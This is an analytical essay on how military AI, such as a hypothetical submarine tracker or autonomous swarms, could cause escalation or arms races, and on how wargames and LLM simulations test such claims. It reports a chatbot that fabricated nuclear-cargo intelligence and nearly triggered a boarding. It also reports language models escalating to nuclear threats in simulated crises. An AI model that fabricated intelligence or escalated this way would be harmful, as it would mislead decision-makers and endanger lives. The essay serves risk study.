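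The sceptics currently have the better case, since Stefanick's calculations can be checked and the optimistic forecasts mostly describe what a complete network might do. The sceptics' case is also less vulnerable to rapid progress in software, because it depends more on the ocean than on the state of AI, and an algorithm cannot recover a sound that never reached the sensor. Cheaper sensors in much greater numbers would challenge it more seriously. Stefanick has worked on undersea warfare research since 1985, and the Defense Department cleared his article for publication, so it may omit things that the US Navy knows.

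### Military use: what would the navy do with it?

A navy would probably buy the tracker to find attack submarines, which threaten its ships. But a network that can detect attack submarines may also detect missile submarines, and an operation against either kind can endanger the other. Stefanick notes that ordinary naval operations near the protected waters where China and Russia keep their missile submarines could threaten those submarines even if nobody intended it.

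Rivals also have reasons to suspect intent. In 2018, the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that a missile-armed Chinese submarine would give China a capability "that must be countered". He may have meant missile defence, submarine hunting or both, and a Chinese planner would have to allow for each.

A navy could also use the tracker defensively, to check whether a hostile submarine is following one of its own missile submarines out of port, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing.

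Assessors should also ask which other missions the navy would have to give up. According to Stefanick, the most plausible way to threaten missile boats is to trail them continuously, starting in peacetime, which would occupy a large share of America's attack submarines. In a war over Taiwan, the same submarines would have to attack Chinese ships and protect American carriers. This makes a sustained hunt less likely than the sensor's performance alone would suggest.

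### Consequences: how would the rival react?

Altmann's stability criteria identify the dangers but give little detail on how they arise. Chyba (2020) offers more detailed questions in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, grouped along three axes: the pace and diffusion of the technology, its implications for deterrence and defence, and its effects on decisions in a crisis. The table applies these questions to the tracker.

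| Axis | Question | Tentative answer for the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and diffusion | Is it a weapon or an enabling technology? | An enabling technology, which is harder to limit by treaty |
| | Will its cost, complexity, required know-how or commercial uses make it spread quickly? | The software may spread quickly, but quiet submarines and ocean sensors will not |
| | Will important advances remain invisible to adversaries? | Yes for better algorithms, no for a very large sensor network |
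| | Is it advancing too fast for states to negotiate limits? | Probably for the software, but not for ships and sensors |
| Deterrence and defence | Could its use cause enough damage to provoke a nuclear response? | Not by itself, but the sinking of a missile boat might |
| | Could the victim identify the attacker? | Perhaps not at once, if a boat simply disappeared |
| | Could a rival mistake its use for preparation for a first strike? | Yes, especially if trailing increased during a crisis |
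| | Are there credible defences, and would they be stabilising? | Decoys and quieter boats probably would be, but attacks on the sensors might look like the start of a war |
| Crisis decision-making | Would it improve first-strike capability so much that a rival might fire first, or retaliate with less deliberation? | Only if it located nearly every boat at once, or the rival believed that it did |
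| | Would it change how much time leaders have, or how well they understand the situation? | It could make the rival feel rushed, but also warn a defender about hunters |
| | Is a "normal accident" likely? | Less likely while people check each contact, more likely if the tracker directs weapons automatically |

Chyba draws on the theory of normal accidents, which are serious failures in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too fast for people to intervene. The usual measures against error may not prevent such failures and can make them worse.

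The answers depend on the adversary. Missile defence might help deter North Korea, which has few intercontinental missiles, yet make China fear that it could not retaliate after an American first strike. The tracker would likewise threaten some states more than others. American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times as large as Russian or Chinese submarines do, and Stefanick estimates that searching for them would take about ten times as long. A rival that also has mobile missiles on land would lose less if the navy found its submarines.

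Where a weapon is deployed can also change its strategic effects. Putting several warheads on one missile in a vulnerable silo makes the silo a tempting target, because an attacker can destroy many warheads with one or two of its own. The same missile is not a tempting target on a submarine that nobody can find, though it may still add to a rival's fear of a massive attack. A working system for tracking submarines would make it a more tempting target.

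Doctrine is the way armed forces plan to use what they have. Chyba's example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy introduced it in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for its battleships, while the Japanese and American navies saw that it could change sea power and deployed it accordingly. The danger of the tracker depends on the doctrine of both sides: whether the navy plans to hunt missile boats during a conventional war, and whether the rival would respond to the loss of one with nuclear weapons.

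Chyba also observes that strategic stability depends on perception. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tracker really has a 6 percent chance of locating all four boats, but the rival believes there is a 30 percent chance that the navy has a secret method that finds every boat. The rival would then put the chance of losing all four at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.06, or about 34 percent, and would plan for a danger more than five times as large as the real one. Making the sensor slightly better or worse would hardly change the rival's estimate.

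Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. A country cannot develop a credible missile defence without tests that its rivals can watch, but it can improve an algorithm without their noticing. Rivals who cannot see what has changed are more likely to assume the worst.

*The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an essay on conventional threats to nuclear forces, says that a rival that feels exposed may build more weapons, diversify the ways it delivers them, disperse its forces or lower its threshold for launching. The essay's claim that none of these responses enhances stability seems too strong. Dispersal could give the rival less reason to fire early, because dispersed forces are harder to destroy together, whereas launching on warning would make a false alarm far more dangerous. Assessors should consider each response separately and ask which ones the rival could afford.

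### Limits: what could the two sides agree?

The tracker does badly on at least one of the stability criteria, so Altmann's method requires assessors to look for ways to limit it. They should consider whether to intervene in research, development or testing, which legitimate uses to protect, and how each side could check that the other is complying.

Verification is the main obstacle. Altmann pointed out in a 2017 lecture that outside observers cannot see whether a weapon is autonomous, and that inspecting its software would be too intrusive. The ships and sensors that supply the tracker's data are easier to observe, so a promise not to trail missile boats, or not to place sensors in certain waters, would be more credible than a limit in the tracker's software. The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, suggests that states may need to restrain their deployment of anti-submarine capabilities.

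### Recording the assessment

A written assessment should let readers who disagree with it find exactly where they disagree. Stefanick's calculation is a good model because he states the detection range, search speed, patrol area and absence of countermeasures separately. A reader who thinks AI will double the detection range can halve the 63 days and see how the conclusions change.

Strategic effects need the same treatment, although many of the inputs are judgements. The record should set out the causal chain link by link, with the main assumption behind each link, the assessors' confidence in it and the signs that would confirm or refute it. An entry for the tracker might look like this, with illustrative confidence levels.

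| Link in the causal chain | Main assumption | Confidence | Sign in favour | Sign against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps the navy detect submarines at longer range | Gains in tests carry over to noisy, unfamiliar waters | High for a small gain, low for a large one | The tracker finds boats that try to evade it in sea trials | The gain disappears in new waters or against decoys |
| The navy can hold all four boats at once | It has enough sensors and attack submarines | Low | Crews keep contact with several boats for weeks | Crews soon lose contact |
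| The rival believes that its boats are exposed | It hears about the tracker and distrusts reassurance | Medium | Its officials cite the tracker when they ask for money | Its patrols and spending do not change |
| The rival protects or enlarges its force | It can afford to | Medium | It buys decoys, escorts or more submarines | It cuts its submarine budget |
| The rival prepares to launch earlier in a crisis | It does not trust its protective measures | Low | Its exercises rehearse launch on warning | It keeps its missiles at low readiness |

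Writing out the chain shows that its second link can be skipped. The rival can come to believe that its boats are exposed even if the navy never manages to hold all four at once. Disproving the second link would therefore not rule out an arms race, and an assessor who stopped there would miss the most likely route to one.

The signs are most useful if assessors choose them before fielding, when nobody has a result to defend. The signs also need to distinguish the tracker's effect from other causes. A rival may order new submarines because its old ones are wearing out, so an order that follows the tracker's announcement is only weak evidence. Internal documents or speeches that mention the tracker would be stronger evidence.

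Stabilising effects belong in the same record. If the tracker helps the navy protect its own missile boats, its leaders have less reason to fire early in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe similarly mixed effects from small satellites. Large constellations could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers, but they could also replace a few vulnerable warning and communication satellites with a network that is much harder to destroy.

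Experts sometimes disagree even about whether a weapon is stabilising or destabilising overall. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which are launched by rocket and then glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, can get past some missile defences. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that this should strengthen deterrence, because a state that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to build more missiles. Chyba cites the defence analyst Dean Wilkening, who argues that the target of a glide vehicle can remain unclear until the last few minutes, and that this might lead China to launch nuclear missiles while the glide vehicles are still in flight. Fetter and Sankaran reply that uncertainty about the target could also be a reason to wait.

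Both arguments are reasonable. A single stability score would hide the disagreement, so it is better to record the two effects separately and say when each would matter. For example, the gain from more secure retaliation applies mainly in peacetime, while the danger of misreading an attack arises after a war has begun.

### How assessments go wrong

Assessors who study one system alone may miss the combination that frightens a rival. Chyba considers satellites that follow mobile missiles, hypersonic weapons that strike them before they move, and cyber weapons, and finds the combination more dangerous than its parts. The same applies to the tracker. Suppose one of the rival's four boats survives with 12 missiles, and the country using the tracker also has a missile defence that stops 80 percent of them. Only two or three will arrive. Assessors who studied only the tracker would count the surviving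 boat as an adequate deterrent. Those who studied only the missile defence would also conclude that the rival's deterrent was adequate if they assumed all four boats were safe.

A useful assessment also considers at least the rival's first response to a new system, because that response can remove the original danger or create a new one. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a Russian glide vehicle could reduce, from about 14 minutes to two, the time an American president has to decide on launching land-based missiles after radar confirms the attack. The calculation assumes that the United States would keep requiring radar confirmation. It could instead accept separate satellite detections of the launch and of the hot vehicle in flight, which would restore some time but mean relying on satellites alone.

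Worst cases can mislead when assessors present them as forecasts, because a chain of plausible steps can feel more certain than it is. If a scenario has four steps and each is 70 percent likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The claim that only 5 percent of submarines would survive may be such a scenario if it depends on every part of a large network working well together in wartime. Assessors should still consider the worst case, because the rival may base its plans on it. They can assign a low probability to the tracker performing that well and a higher one to the rival fearing that it will.

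Finally, a programme's sponsor has an interest in a favourable answer and may sincerely believe it. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. It had learned from images of a single missile seen at an angle, and it failed when a sensor viewed several missiles from almost directly above. A sponsor who passed on the program's estimate in good faith would have misled assessors.

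Even a very low error rate can be misleading. Fetter and Sankaran note that an algorithm that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for missile launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This would happen if there were a million other vehicles for each launcher. A sponsor could truthfully report that the algorithm almost never misidentifies a vehicle, even though 99 percent of its alarms would be false.

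Outsiders have corrected sponsors before. After President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence in 1983, a study by the American Physical Society found that crucial parts would need to improve by several orders of magnitude. Altmann counts the study among the important factors in the government's later decision to give up on complete protection. But outsiders often lack secret data and may have their own commitments, as Altmann does to arms control. A workable arrangement would be for the sponsor to supply the test results and explain the system, and for people with security clearance but no stake in the programme to judge how a rival would respond.

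## Ways military AI could cause escalation or an arms race

Writers on military AI repeatedly describe the same seven ways it could cause escalation or an arms race, so an assessor writing out a causal chain for a new system can reuse many of the steps they describe. The evidence is stronger for some of the seven than for others. For example, armies have used cheap drones often enough to show how rivals respond, but there is no public record of opposing autonomous weapons starting a war that their owners did not want.

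| Route | What it needs | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter decision times | Leaders who believe they must act before an attack lands | AI has sped up conventional targeting in war; the nuclear step is argued |
| Autonomous systems reacting to each other | Both sides deploy them close together, with permission to fire | Argued, with analogies from financial and online markets |
| False or manipulated warning | Many alarms, few attacks and weak checks | Real false alarms before modern AI; one AI-related near miss in 2026 |
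| Over-reliance on AI advice | Decision-makers who cannot or do not check it | The same near miss |
| Lower political cost | Leaders who would hesitate to risk a crew | Observed in crises and conflicts, and tested in surveys and wargames |
| Spread of cheap systems | Commercial parts and software that people can copy | Spread observed; its effect on nuclear risk disputed |
| Arming against unseen software | Rivals who fear what they cannot measure | Official statements and spending, with causes that are hard to separate |

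### Shorter decision times

The time a leader has to decide how to respond to an incoming missile is its flight time minus the minutes officers need to detect it, confirm the warning and carry out an order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. It argues that hypersonic glide vehicles, which use AI-enabled guidance, cut this to less than ten minutes. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous American options were proposed in the early days, and the government had time to reject them.

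AI can also speed up a conventional war that then turns nuclear. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (SIPRI, 2025), examines this possibility, starting from the fact that nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead. A state that used AI to disable such a satellite to help its conventional forces might seem to be attacking its opponent's nuclear deterrent.

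Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on two uses of AI: decision support, and autonomy in conventional weapons that could hit nuclear forces. In both cases, they find that much of the risk depends on factors outside the software, such as how quickly a country can launch and who must authorise it. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to act on a mistake. Requiring several people to authorise a launch also reduces the risk, though outsiders may not know which countries do this. SIPRI suggests that China may require a collective decision, while AI Frontiers reports that China's top military leader alone holds the authority.

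The paper leaves open whether AI creates new nuclear risks or worsens old ones, a question SIPRI later put to experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The 2026 Iran war showed how much AI can speed up conventional targeting. But it did not test whether faster targeting by one side frightens the other into launching nuclear weapons, because Iran had no known nuclear weapons.

AI might also give leaders more time to decide. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that early-warning systems already use some automation and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the time for confirmation from ten minutes to four, the leader gains six minutes. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can also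 overwhelm decision-makers with information, which could use up the time saved.

A secure second-strike capability relieves the pressure to act quickly better than faster software does, so the risk is greatest for states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike or that plan to launch on warning anyway.

### Autonomous systems that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, made the standard argument that autonomous weapons would lead to both arms racing and escalation. It has eight premises:

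1. A weapon that waits for no human decision and needs no radio link reacts faster than one that does, so armed forces have a strong reason to want it.
2. Much of the technology is civilian, and autonomy comes down to software, which people can copy or steal. Other states can therefore follow the first one that deploys such weapons.
3. When a new technology promises a clear advantage, rivals watch each other, guess at what they cannot see and hurry.
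4. In a crisis, opposing swarms may operate close together. Their software must respond to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive.
5. Rivals cannot test their systems against each other beforehand, so nobody can predict how the two sets of software will interact.
6. A false sign, such as sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, could therefore start an exchange of fire before anyone checked it.
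7. Swarms are cheap, keep soldiers out of danger and are hard to defend against, which rewards the side that attacks first.
8. Swarms could attack nuclear launchers, sensors and command systems. Even if an attacker had little confidence of success, the possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous.

Altmann and Sauer conclude that states should ban weapons that remove humans from life-and-death decisions. They concede that the escalation they describe would not occur if only one side had such weapons.

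The premises about speed and copying have held up well. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer wrote that such weapons were not yet operational. According to Vision of Humanity, which reports on the Global Peace Index, Russia has since fielded V2U drones that identify targets without a human operator and carry chips from the American company Nvidia. Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so.

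The claims about how military AI could escalate a crisis rest on analogies to commercial software. On 6 May 2010, automated trading played an essential part in a sudden collapse of American share prices. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing software raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and the stock exchange had circuit breakers that suspended trading, but no authority could impose a similar pause on two hostile armies.

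In a simple model, the rules that each side programs determine whether a conflict escalates, and speed determines how long people have to stop it. If each side answers an attack with 20 percent more force than it received, the force grows to about a thousand times the original after 38 responses. If people take a day over each response, they have more than five weeks to stop, but if software responds once a second, they have 38 seconds. If each side instead answers with 20 percent less force, the fighting dies down at any speed. Designers can choose the second rule, but neither side could be sure that the other had done so.

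Misread signals make such a rule harder to design. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe a hypothetical scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate to war, partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot as a signal. The difficulty is plausible, since a warning shot works only if the recipient understands that the miss was deliberate.

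Altmann and Sauer also argue that commanders would feel pressure to fire early to avoid losing their swarms. This is in some tension with their description of swarms as cheap and disposable, since a commander has less reason to fire early if the swarm is easy to replace. The pressure would be greater if the swarm protected something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier.

Automation could also restrain fighting. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that automated warning systems could pause engagements when they detect risk factors. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine reports that Deeks recommends that allies test their AI systems against each other in adversarial settings. Such tests would reveal some bad interactions, though a real opponent's software would differ from an ally's.

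### False and manipulated warning

Attack warning systems, like systems that search for missile launchers, produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a system screens 10,000 events a year, gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless ones and detects 99 percent of real attacks. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000. These four numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real system.

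The system then gives about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a year and 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 real ones, or about one real alarm every thousand years. A given alarm therefore has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being real. Perfect detection would hardly change this chance, because harmless events cause nearly all the alarms. The table shows what does change it.

| Assumptions | False alarms | False alarms for each real one |
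|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 a year | About 10,000 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01 percent | 1 a year | About 1,000 |
| A second, independent system of equal accuracy must agree | 1 in 100 years | About 10 |
| Original system, in a crisis with a 10 percent chance of attack within a month | 0.8 in that month | About 8 |

In peacetime, an officer who dismissed every alarm from the original system would almost always be right. In the crisis, the same alarm is more than a thousand times as likely to be real, but it is still probably false. Tension therefore makes a false alarm more dangerous even if the system works as before.

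An independent check does far more good than a tenfold improvement in the software. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly sent a recording of an exercise attack beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

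AI could weaken such checks by making one piece of information look like several. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes a response. An officer then sees three consistent reports of one invented event. No such error was reported in either of the two recent military exercises that Eurasia Review discusses.

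An adversary could also poison a system's data, which in another of Deeks's scenarios leads a state to go to war by mistake. An attacker usually wants to hide its preparations rather than make a nuclear power think it is under attack, but a third party that wanted two other states to fight would have a stronger motive to cause a false alarm. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to and shared false AI-generated images online.

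The case for using AI in warning is strongest where a mistake would do little harm. In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warning for, with priority given to tasks such as planning evasive manoeuvres. If a submarine evades an attack that isn't real, it wastes some fuel. Zala also thinks that AI could help verify arms control agreements and, by detecting anomalies, make a state more confident that its second-strike forces would survive. AI tools for spotting early signs of escalation also exist, but Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* finds that such peaceful uses remain fragmented and underfunded.

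### Over-reliance on AI advice about using force

Erskine and Miller distinguish between automated self-defence, in which a machine responds by itself, and decision support. Their main concern about decision support is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. This bias becomes dangerous when the output affects a decision to use force and the people involved lack the time, knowledge or inclination to check it.

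The clearest case occurred in spring 2026. An intelligence analyst at a US special operations headquarters in Hawaii asked a chatbot to evaluate a Chinese cargo ship's manifest, according to BusinessToday's *Ghosts in the machine*, which relays a CNN investigation. The chatbot combined public data with secret intercepts and falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. Without verifying the findings, the analyst used AI again to format them as a standard intelligence briefing. Commanders trusted the report and authorised an interception. Armed personnel were ready to board and warplanes were in the air when a last-minute intervention stopped the operation.

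The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the basic account to the Department of War. A source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", though that may be too strong, since nobody knows how China would have responded to the boarding. Still, an AI error passed through several people and nearly caused a use of force before a person stopped it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, criticises the technology industry for paying more attention to imaginary disasters.

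AI Frontiers argues that political leaders will not hand a nuclear decision to AI or follow its advice against their own judgment, because they are confident in themselves and would face a public outcry. It adds that nobody has linked the decision to start the 2026 Iran war to such reliance on AI. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI for nuclear operations was a lower priority at the Pentagon than AI for planning, intelligence and office work. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns, however, that AI is already being integrated into these systems without adequate safeguards.

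The argument that self-confident leaders won't defer to AI is persuasive when applied to the order to launch, but much weaker when applied to the information they receive. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to go to war may still read a briefing that a chatbot wrote, and the commanders in the Chinese ship case seem to have trusted the report's format.

Some advice is also easier to check than other advice. SIPRI notes that AI may predict where a ballistic missile will land but fail to infer what an adversary intends. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, add that a government can rarely learn afterwards whether advice to start a war was wrong. If a government strikes first because software interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, it will never see what those troops would otherwise have done. Someone could have inspected the Chinese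 ship's cargo, whereas errors about intentions may go unnoticed and uncorrected.

Erskine and Miller expect AI to contribute more directly to such decisions soon, but acknowledge that this is speculative. They also point out that America's 18 intelligence organisations might each develop their own systems and give the president conflicting advice. That could cause confusion in a crisis, though the disagreement might also prompt someone to check the advice.

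In Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could encourage restraint by helping leaders recognise when a rival is acting out of fear and when their own actions have contributed to that fear. Their evidence comes from thought experiments about past crises. The idea is attractive because leaders in a security dilemma often fail to see this, but it requires AI to infer intentions, which SIPRI considers a weakness of current systems.

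### Lower political cost of uncrewed systems

A drone has no pilot who might die or be captured, so leaders can use one in disputes where they would not risk a crew. Altmann and Sauer expected this to make the use of force more likely. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, agrees that leaders with drones use force in more situations, but finds that the resulting incidents tend to escalate less. Drones can provide intelligence that prevents a larger conflict, they offend the target's honour less, and their owners are less likely to retaliate when they lose one.

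As a recent example, MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg also thinks the 1960 summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev would probably have continued if the American spy plane the Soviet Union shot down had been a drone.

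His evidence includes wargames with 28 professionals and seven survey experiments, according to a review by Alnajar. Officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed Shahed 129 than an equally threatening crewed Su-25. In another review, Schleusener notes that drone losses rarely create public pressure to retaliate.

Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines the greater number of incidents with their lower severity to estimate total violence. Drones could raise or lower that total. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a wider conflict. That gives an expected 0.2 wider conflicts a year. If drones cut the chance to 0.5 percent but raise the number of incidents to 60, the expected figure rises to 0.3. With 30 incidents, it falls to 0.15. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good estimates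 of the real ones.

The tolerance Lin-Greenberg describes also applies mainly to losing a drone, not to the damage it does. A drone that killed a head of government would probably provoke much the same response as a piloted aircraft would. Autonomy may reduce the tolerance further. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's, but Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

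### Rapid spread of cheap systems

About 100 countries now have access to military drones, according to MIT News. Many of these drones still depend on a remote pilot, so the number does not measure the spread of autonomous weapons. But making a remotely piloted drone autonomous can be a small step. Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that a state could already convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire by itself when simple software recognised a pattern. Jamming gives states an incentive to do so, because a drone that needs no control link keeps working when an opponent jams communications.

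This spread can cause escalation only if the new owners can threaten something a rival considers vital. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the spread of capabilities, shorter decision times and great powers' perceptions of threat among the links between smaller wars and wider AI risks.

The closest test so far came when Ukraine, according to SIPRI, used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. These are parts of Russia's nuclear deterrent, and Ukraine attacked them with relatively cheap systems and no nuclear weapons of its own. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond to these strikes with them. The change in doctrine shows that drones worried Russia, but not how much AI contributed to that worry.

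Bombers at an airbase are also much easier to hit than submarines at sea or missiles in hardened silos. SIPRI expects large and diverse arsenals to remain relatively secure, because destroying them would still take many powerful weapons. It is more concerned about India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose forces are smaller and less diverse. Cheap systems might therefore have little effect on the balance between the United States and Russia but increase the pressure on countries with smaller arsenals to fire early.

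### Arming against a rival's unseen software

Governments tend to assume the worst about a rival's unseen software, which leads to an arms race if they also think that software could decide a war. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead, first in bombers and then in missiles.

AI Frontiers argues that AI makes such fears worse because leaders see the competition as winner-takes-all. China has long deterred the United States with far fewer nuclear warheads, and its arsenal of roughly 600 is still only 16 percent the size of America's. Leaders who see AI as winner-takes-all would not feel safe with 16 percent of a rival's AI capability. The US National Security Strategy states that AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in the field. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better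 model than Americans expected, many Americans called it a "Sputnik moment".

Companies can profit from this anxiety. Erskine and Miller note that OpenAI declared the AI race would be "effectively over" if American firms lost access to copyrighted training data while Chinese developers kept theirs. A warning about a rival's software may be correct, but officials should check whether its source stands to profit from it.

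The closest evidence to a measured arms-race effect concerns nuclear weapons. SIPRI judges that China's nuclear build-up is probably due partly to fears about advanced American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous. China has other possible motives, including American missile defence, so it is hard to tell how much of the build-up is a response to AI.

Altmann and Sauer propose a partial remedy in which weapons would keep secure records of their sensor data and the commands people gave them. A state accused of breaking a ban would hand over the relevant records in encrypted form. Investigators could then learn whether a person had controlled a particular attack, but not how well the software would perform in the next war, which is what a worried rival most wants to know.

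The evidence for this route is also easy to overstate, because governments and companies would invest heavily in AI for economic reasons even without a military rival.

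## Testing the predictions with wargames, simulations and expert forecasts

To estimate whether a weapon would make a crisis worse, assessors can run wargames with human players, run experiments with officers or officials, simulate crises with language models as the players, or ask specialists to score the likely effects. Each method tests something different, and much of the confusion about the results comes from treating one kind of result as if it were another.

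### What each method can test

In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders, and a control team decides what follows from their moves. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes such games as a way to study human judgment where real data are scarce. There are no real data on nuclear war between states. The players' reasons matter as much as their moves, so organisers question players afterwards, for example about which intelligence they ignored. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes one such game, which RAND built to help the US Defense Department think about nuclear deterrence in a war that has already begun.

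A wargame can show whether the rival's team notices a new weapon, what they think it is for and how they respond. Games with human players are expensive, so organisers rarely run enough of them to show how often a response would occur. Suppose the rival's team puts its missiles on alert in six of ten games with the weapon and three of ten without it. If the weapon made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 percent, organisers would need about 40 games of each version. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory complain that most self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed fall well short of such standards and lack enough control games.

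In an experiment, researchers ask more people a narrower question and assign them at random to different versions of it, as in Lin-Greenberg's surveys about shooting down crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites another experiment, by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggests that an automated system can make a nuclear threat more credible because it leaves people less control. Experiments are particularly useful for studying how officers use AI advice, because researchers can give them a report written by AI, plant an error in it and count how many of them check. The weakness of experiments is that people answering a questionnaire have no opponent and nothing to lose.

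Language models can play hundreds of wargames in hours. The results directly describe only the model's own behavior, so they are most useful to a ministry that plans to take advice from that model. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that strategists already use such models for decision support. RAND has also built a prototype that simulates several decision-makers and their misperceptions. In *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues present it as a way to flag strategies that are riskier than they look, but they do not expect it to identify good ones.

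Expert scoring covers the most ground for the least money. It records what specialists expect, so it also reproduces whatever they have all overlooked.

Assessors should choose a method based on which link in the causal chain they are least sure of. If they doubt that operators will check a system's output, they need an experiment with operators. If they don't know how a rival's leaders would respond, they need wargames with human players, in which specialists on that country play the rival. Scoring is better for deciding which of a dozen technologies to examine first.

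### What the King's College London study counted

Before 2026, researchers had found that language models could escalate simulated conflicts. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of simulated nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful moves were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for 12 later models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly susceptible to how the scenario was framed.

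Payne's study, from February 2026, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They were given a description of each option but not its number on Payne's scale.

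King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the best-known result as AI models threatening nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. The figure in the underlying paper covers all nuclear signalling, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". Both sides signalled at least this much in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and at least one side did in all 21. Panda and Reddie, who study such games, mistakenly give 95 percent as the share in which at least one side signalled.

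The paper also gives a second 95 percent figure, for games with "tactical nuclear use", but this label is misleading too. Payne counted every action at or above 450 on the scale, the value assigned to a limited nuclear strike. Two of the options above 450, a threat against major cities and a final warning, don't involve firing anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower than 20.

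The table gives the results by model. Each model had 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

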